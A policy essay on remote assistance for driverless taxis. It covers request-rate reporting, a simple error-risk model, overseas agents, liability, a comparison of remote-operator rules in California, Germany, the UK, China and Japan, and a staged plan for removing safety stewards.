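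The rate at which vehicles request help would only partly show how autonomous they are, though Markey's office wants it for that purpose. Waymo's cars sometimes request help when they could proceed without it, so a cautious fleet may have a higher rate than a reckless one. Publishing the rate alone could encourage companies to make their vehicles request help less often.

California has had a similar problem with *disengagements*, occasions when a test vehicle left autonomous mode. Under its April 2026 rules, the DMV stopped collecting disengagement reports because they mixed failures with routine and precautionary interventions. Developers should publish request rates together with wrong answers and missed requests, so that a fall in requests is not mistaken for progress when the vehicles are making more mistakes without asking for help.

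California's new reports cover system failures, hard braking, stranded vehicles and mileage, but the California State Assembly does not list requests for help among them. Senator Markey has urged federal safety officials to investigate and accused the companies of "a stunning lack of transparency" (Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026)). His office also announced a bill that would set standards for remote agents' location, qualifications and connection delay, and require companies to report on remote assistance.

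### Judging the vehicle and its agents together

The companies say that giving a vehicle advice is not the same as driving it. At a Senate hearing in February 2026, Waymo said that its vehicle was "always in charge of the dynamic driving task" and that an agent's information was "just one additional input".

Koopman replies that an accelerator pedal is also just one input to the computer that controls a modern car's power. He adds that being in charge of a task is different from doing all of it, and that an agent who tells the vehicle the colour of a traffic light has done part of the driving. His concern is whether the robotaxi and its remote assistant are acceptably safe together.

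The pedal is an imperfect comparison, because the ADS can reject an agent's answer and still brakes for obstacles. Under Shi and colleagues' proposed test, naming the colour of a light is assistance, because the vehicle uses the information to understand the scene, not to operate the brakes. But that test only determines what to call the agent. Koopman is right that a safety assessment has to cover both, as a small calculation shows.

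Let *q* be the share of difficult scenes in which the ADS asks for help, *e* the agents' error rate, and *a* the chance that the ADS acts on a wrong answer. When it does not ask, it makes a mistake at the rate *m*. The chance of a mistake in a difficult scene is then

*qea* + (1 − *q*)*m*.

With invented values of 90% for *q*, 0.1% for *e*, 50% for *a* and 1% for *m*, the chance of a mistake is 0.145%, and more than two-thirds of the mistakes come from scenes in which the ADS did not request help. If the developer then changes the software so that it requests help in only 80% of difficult scenes, the chance of a mistake rises to 0.24%. Separate reviews of the agents and the request rate would find nothing wrong, because the agents are as accurate as before and the request rate has fallen.

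### Overseas agents and foreign licences

Waymo is the only one of the seven developers with agents abroad. It has centres in Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). About half its agents work overseas, according to Markey's office, and they need a local driving licence but not a US one. A few Motional agents have no licence because a physical disability prevents them from getting one.

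Markey's office argues that anyone who influences a vehicle on US roads should have passed a US test, because traffic rules differ between countries. It also objects that an overseas centre may be governed by foreign law rather than US cybersecurity and privacy rules. In his February letter, Markey warned that hostile actors might seize such a centre and gain "driver-like control of thousands of vehicles" (MLex's *US Senator Markey probes autonomous vehicle companies about remote operators* (2026)).

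Waymo answers that every agent holds a driving licence and is screened for driving history, criminal record, drug use, colour vision and spatial recognition. Its US-based Event Response Team deals with collisions and emergency crews. The company says its overseas staff help it provide a round-the-clock service on a global scale.

A driving licence is a weaker safeguard than Markey's office suggests. The agent who gave the wrong answer in the Austin case was in Michigan, where the driving test does not cover Texas school bus law. Ordinary driving tests also don't cover reading a street from camera images. It would be better to require agents, wherever they live, to pass a test that uses recorded scenes and covers the rules of each city they serve.

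"Driver-like control" overstates what an intruder could do with Waymo's system, because its ordinary agents cannot steer or brake the cars. An intruder could still give hundreds of wrong answers or leave cars waiting for a reply. Waymo should be able to disconnect a whole centre at once, and it needs enough agents elsewhere to manage without it. If half of the 70 agents on duty were in the Philippines, disconnecting the centres there would leave about 35.

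Waymo could largely settle whether overseas agents are less accurate by comparing their error rate with that of domestic agents on the same kinds of question. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1 error in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000, reviewers would have to check about 23,500 answers from each group. A centre that gives 2,000 answers an hour produces that many in about 12 hours, so the difficulty is the cost of reviewing them.

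### Who is responsible for a wrong answer

Waymo's help pages say the car is "responsible for its own driving at all times". Koopman calls this nonsense as a legal claim, because a car is not a legal person. If a remote agent gives the car a wrong answer, responsibility could fall on the agent, the operating company, the developer of the automated driving system or the vehicle's owner. Waymo fills most of these roles itself, but if a service combines one firm's software with another's app and a third's agents, the firms could blame each other.

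The operating company should normally be liable to the injured person, because it decides what the agent sees, how much time the agent has and whether one answer is enough to release the car. Holding the agent personally liable makes sense for deliberate misuse, but for an honest mistake it would punish the person with the least control over the system. The company can recover its costs from the software developer if a badly designed question caused the error.

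California's new rules go partway toward this. A police officer who sees a driverless vehicle break a traffic law can issue a notice to the manufacturer, which must pass it to the DMV within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer marks it as urgent. The notice carries no specified penalty, according to the Assembly's paper, whereas a human driver would face a fine and, after repeated violations, a suspended license.

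Investigators also need to be able to question the agent. SFMTA records that San Francisco wanted every remote assistant and remote driver to have an individual permit and be available to police after a crash. The DMV kept the permit for remote drivers but dropped it for assistants, reasoning that assistants don't drive and that frequent staff changes would make permits a burden. Police in San Francisco may find it hard to interview a witness in the Philippines. This is a stronger objection to overseas staffing than the licence, though a contract could reduce the problem by requiring agents to give evidence by video.

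### How national rules define the remote person

The rules differ in whether they regulate the person or the company. The California entries draw on the California DMV's *Express Terms* (2026), the January text that the DMV adopted in April with minor corrections. The others come from the laws and guidelines named below the table.

| Place and role | Qualifications | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| California: remote assistant | A valid driving licence, and certification for each type of request | Advise the ADS, order a controlled stop and help emergency crews |
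| California: remote driver | An individual permit, and a licence held for three years with a good record | Drive in real time, within tasks described to the DMV |
| Germany: technical supervisor | An engineering or technician's qualification, under the original 2022 ordinance | Approve or suggest manoeuvres, evaluate status signals and deactivate the vehicle |
| Germany: remote driver | A driving licence and special training | Drive, with the legal status of the vehicle's driver |
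| United Kingdom: licensed operator's staff | Left to regulations and licence conditions | Help the operator detect and respond to problems during a journey |
| China: remote safety operator | Training by the operator | Supervise driverless taxis where the city government agrees |
| Japan: supervisor of automated operation | Training by the operator | Monitor remotely or from aboard, and end the automated trip if the monitoring equipment fails |

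Both Californian roles are open to people with foreign licences, which the DMV has told the Assembly it considers valid. The January text allows remote drivers no more than one violation point, while the Assembly's paper gives the limit as zero. The January text also bars anyone who was at fault in an injury crash in the previous three years or convicted of drink- or drug-driving in the previous ten.

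California allows remote drivers of heavy trucks to drive for up to 11 hours within a 14-hour shift. It sets no such limit for remote drivers of robotaxis, although an ordinary taxi driver must take a six-hour break after 12 hours of driving. Companies must describe how they will prevent fatigue in remote drivers. However, fatigue does not depend on the vehicle's weight, and a common limit would be easier to enforce.

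Companies must explain to the DMV how they decide how many remote assistants need to be available at a given time. A regulator could use this requirement to obtain the request rate and answer times that the companies keep from the public.

Germany has separate ordinances for the technical supervisor and the remote driver. Its insurance law requires the vehicle's keeper to insure the technical supervisor's liability, so an injured person's compensation does not depend on what the supervisor can pay. The engineering requirement for technical supervisors is more relevant to diagnosing a fault than to judging a blocked street.

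The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes a licensed operator responsible for problems that arise when a vehicle travels with nobody aboard who could take charge. A separate authorised company is responsible for how the vehicle drives. When an agent's wrong answer leads to bad driving, both could be involved, unless one company holds both roles. The Act also makes it an offence to withhold safety information or give false information about safety, which would help enforce a British version of the audit list.

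In December 2023, China's transport ministry issued guidelines that set a minimum of one remote operator for every three driverless taxis, which has since been relaxed. Such a ratio is easy to inspect but does not show how long a vehicle waits for help. Japan's Road Traffic Act has allowed driverless services under permit since April 2023. After a crash, the remote supervisor must alert the fire service and send someone to the scene, so the law does not rely on remote supervision alone.

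### California's permit stages

California makes companies test with a safety driver, then without one, before they can apply to run a commercial service. At each stage, the California DMV requires at least 50,000 test miles for cars, 500,000 for heavy trucks and 10,000 for low-speed vehicles. Heavy trucks may cover up to 400,000 of the miles for each stage in other states.

These distances cannot show that a car is safe enough to run alone. If a safety driver never has to prevent a crash in 50,000 miles, the true rate could still be as high as one such event in about 17,000 miles, by the rule of three. At that rate, a hundred cars each driving 200 miles a day would have slightly more than one a day. The US has roughly 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles driven, so a company would need about 250 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its cars do no worse.

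Companies therefore also have to submit a *safety case*, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the ADS does not pose an unreasonable risk. According to Inside Global Tech, a law firm's blog, the safety case must address at least 14 areas. The DMV asks for a description of the evidence rather than all of the evidence, which can be highly technical and very long. It may bring in outside experts to review the case.

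Inside Global Tech also notes that the rules leave "unreasonable risk" undefined. The British Act is more specific and requires its safety principles to aim for at least the standard of careful and competent human drivers. This standard isn't numerical, but it rules out comparing a robotaxi with an average that includes drunk and distracted drivers. The DMV could make its test more concrete by asking each company to set limits for the seven audit measures in its safety case and report when it exceeds them.

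### Taking staff out in stages

London, Singapore and the San Francisco Bay Area were at different points in this process in late 2026.

In London, companies were testing with the aim of carrying passengers before the end of the year, according to the London Assembly's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026). The government grants the permit, but Transport for London has to consent, and Transport for London had not yet published its guidance or said when it would.

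The Assembly's transport committee was not convinced that safety results from US cities would carry over to London's streets, or that operators had shown how they would protect riders during an assault or a medical emergency. Evidence of how well agents handle collisions should transfer better than the rest, because agents can use the same skills in Phoenix and London. Local measurements are still needed of how often links drop, how long it takes to clear the road and how often agents give wrong answers about British signs.

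Singapore still requires a safety operator aboard. The Straits Times' *No hands on steering wheel, but fully alert* describes how operators at the transport company ComfortDelGro note abrupt braking, sharp turns and hesitation, and pass their notes to engineers. ComfortDelGro's fleet manager oversees five vehicles and 12 safety operators from a control centre. At Grab, a ride-hailing company, a supervisor of safety operators has already qualified to manage several vehicles remotely.

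It makes sense to train remote staff before removing the people on board, and people who have ridden in the vehicles know where the vehicles tend to hesitate. But managing five vehicles that each have a trained person aboard is much easier than managing five empty ones, so Singapore's current arrangement is weak evidence of how many vehicles one person can support once the vehicles are empty.

Uber and Nuro, which makes driving software, announced on 24 November that they had begun testing in the Bay Area with the driver's seat empty. GeekRadar's *Uber's Lucid robotaxi starts testing with the driver's seat empty* (2026) reports that employees will ride first and the public in early 2027, a few months later than planned. In Houston the cars still have safety operators behind the wheel.

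Employees are a reasonable choice for the first rides because they know how to report a problem and understand the risk they are accepting. But they are unlikely to fall asleep drunk, panic at an unexplained stop or try to open a door in traffic, so a good record with employees is strong evidence about the driving and the remote assistance but little evidence about support for ordinary riders.

An operator could close some of these gaps with the following sequence:

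1. **Rehearse with the steward aboard.** Remote staff handle every request, and the steward acts only to prevent harm. Each time the steward has to act, the operator investigates as if the seat had been empty.
2. **Start small.** Remove the steward from a few vehicles, on slow streets with good coverage and a recovery crew nearby.
3. **Broaden the riders.** After employees, invite people who use wheelchairs, cannot hear a voice call or have never ridden in a driverless car.
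4. **Grow in steps.** Repeat the audit each time the fleet doubles, with more checks each time, and before moving to faster roads.
5. **Put someone back if necessary.** Return a trained person to the vehicles when a measure passes its limit, and keep them there until the operator has corrected the cause.

Remote staff may relax during the rehearsal if they know that a steward is aboard. The operator can avoid this by not telling them which vehicles have a steward and by blocking the cabin camera's view of the steward's seat.

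The last step works only if the operator keeps enough trained stewards on call and sets the limits before the first empty ride. Returning a person to the vehicle would suit only some failures. A steward can stop a car that misreads a closed road, but if the problem is slow responses or a shortage of recovery crews, reducing the fleet would help more. If the vehicle has no steering wheel, the operator may have to suspend the service.
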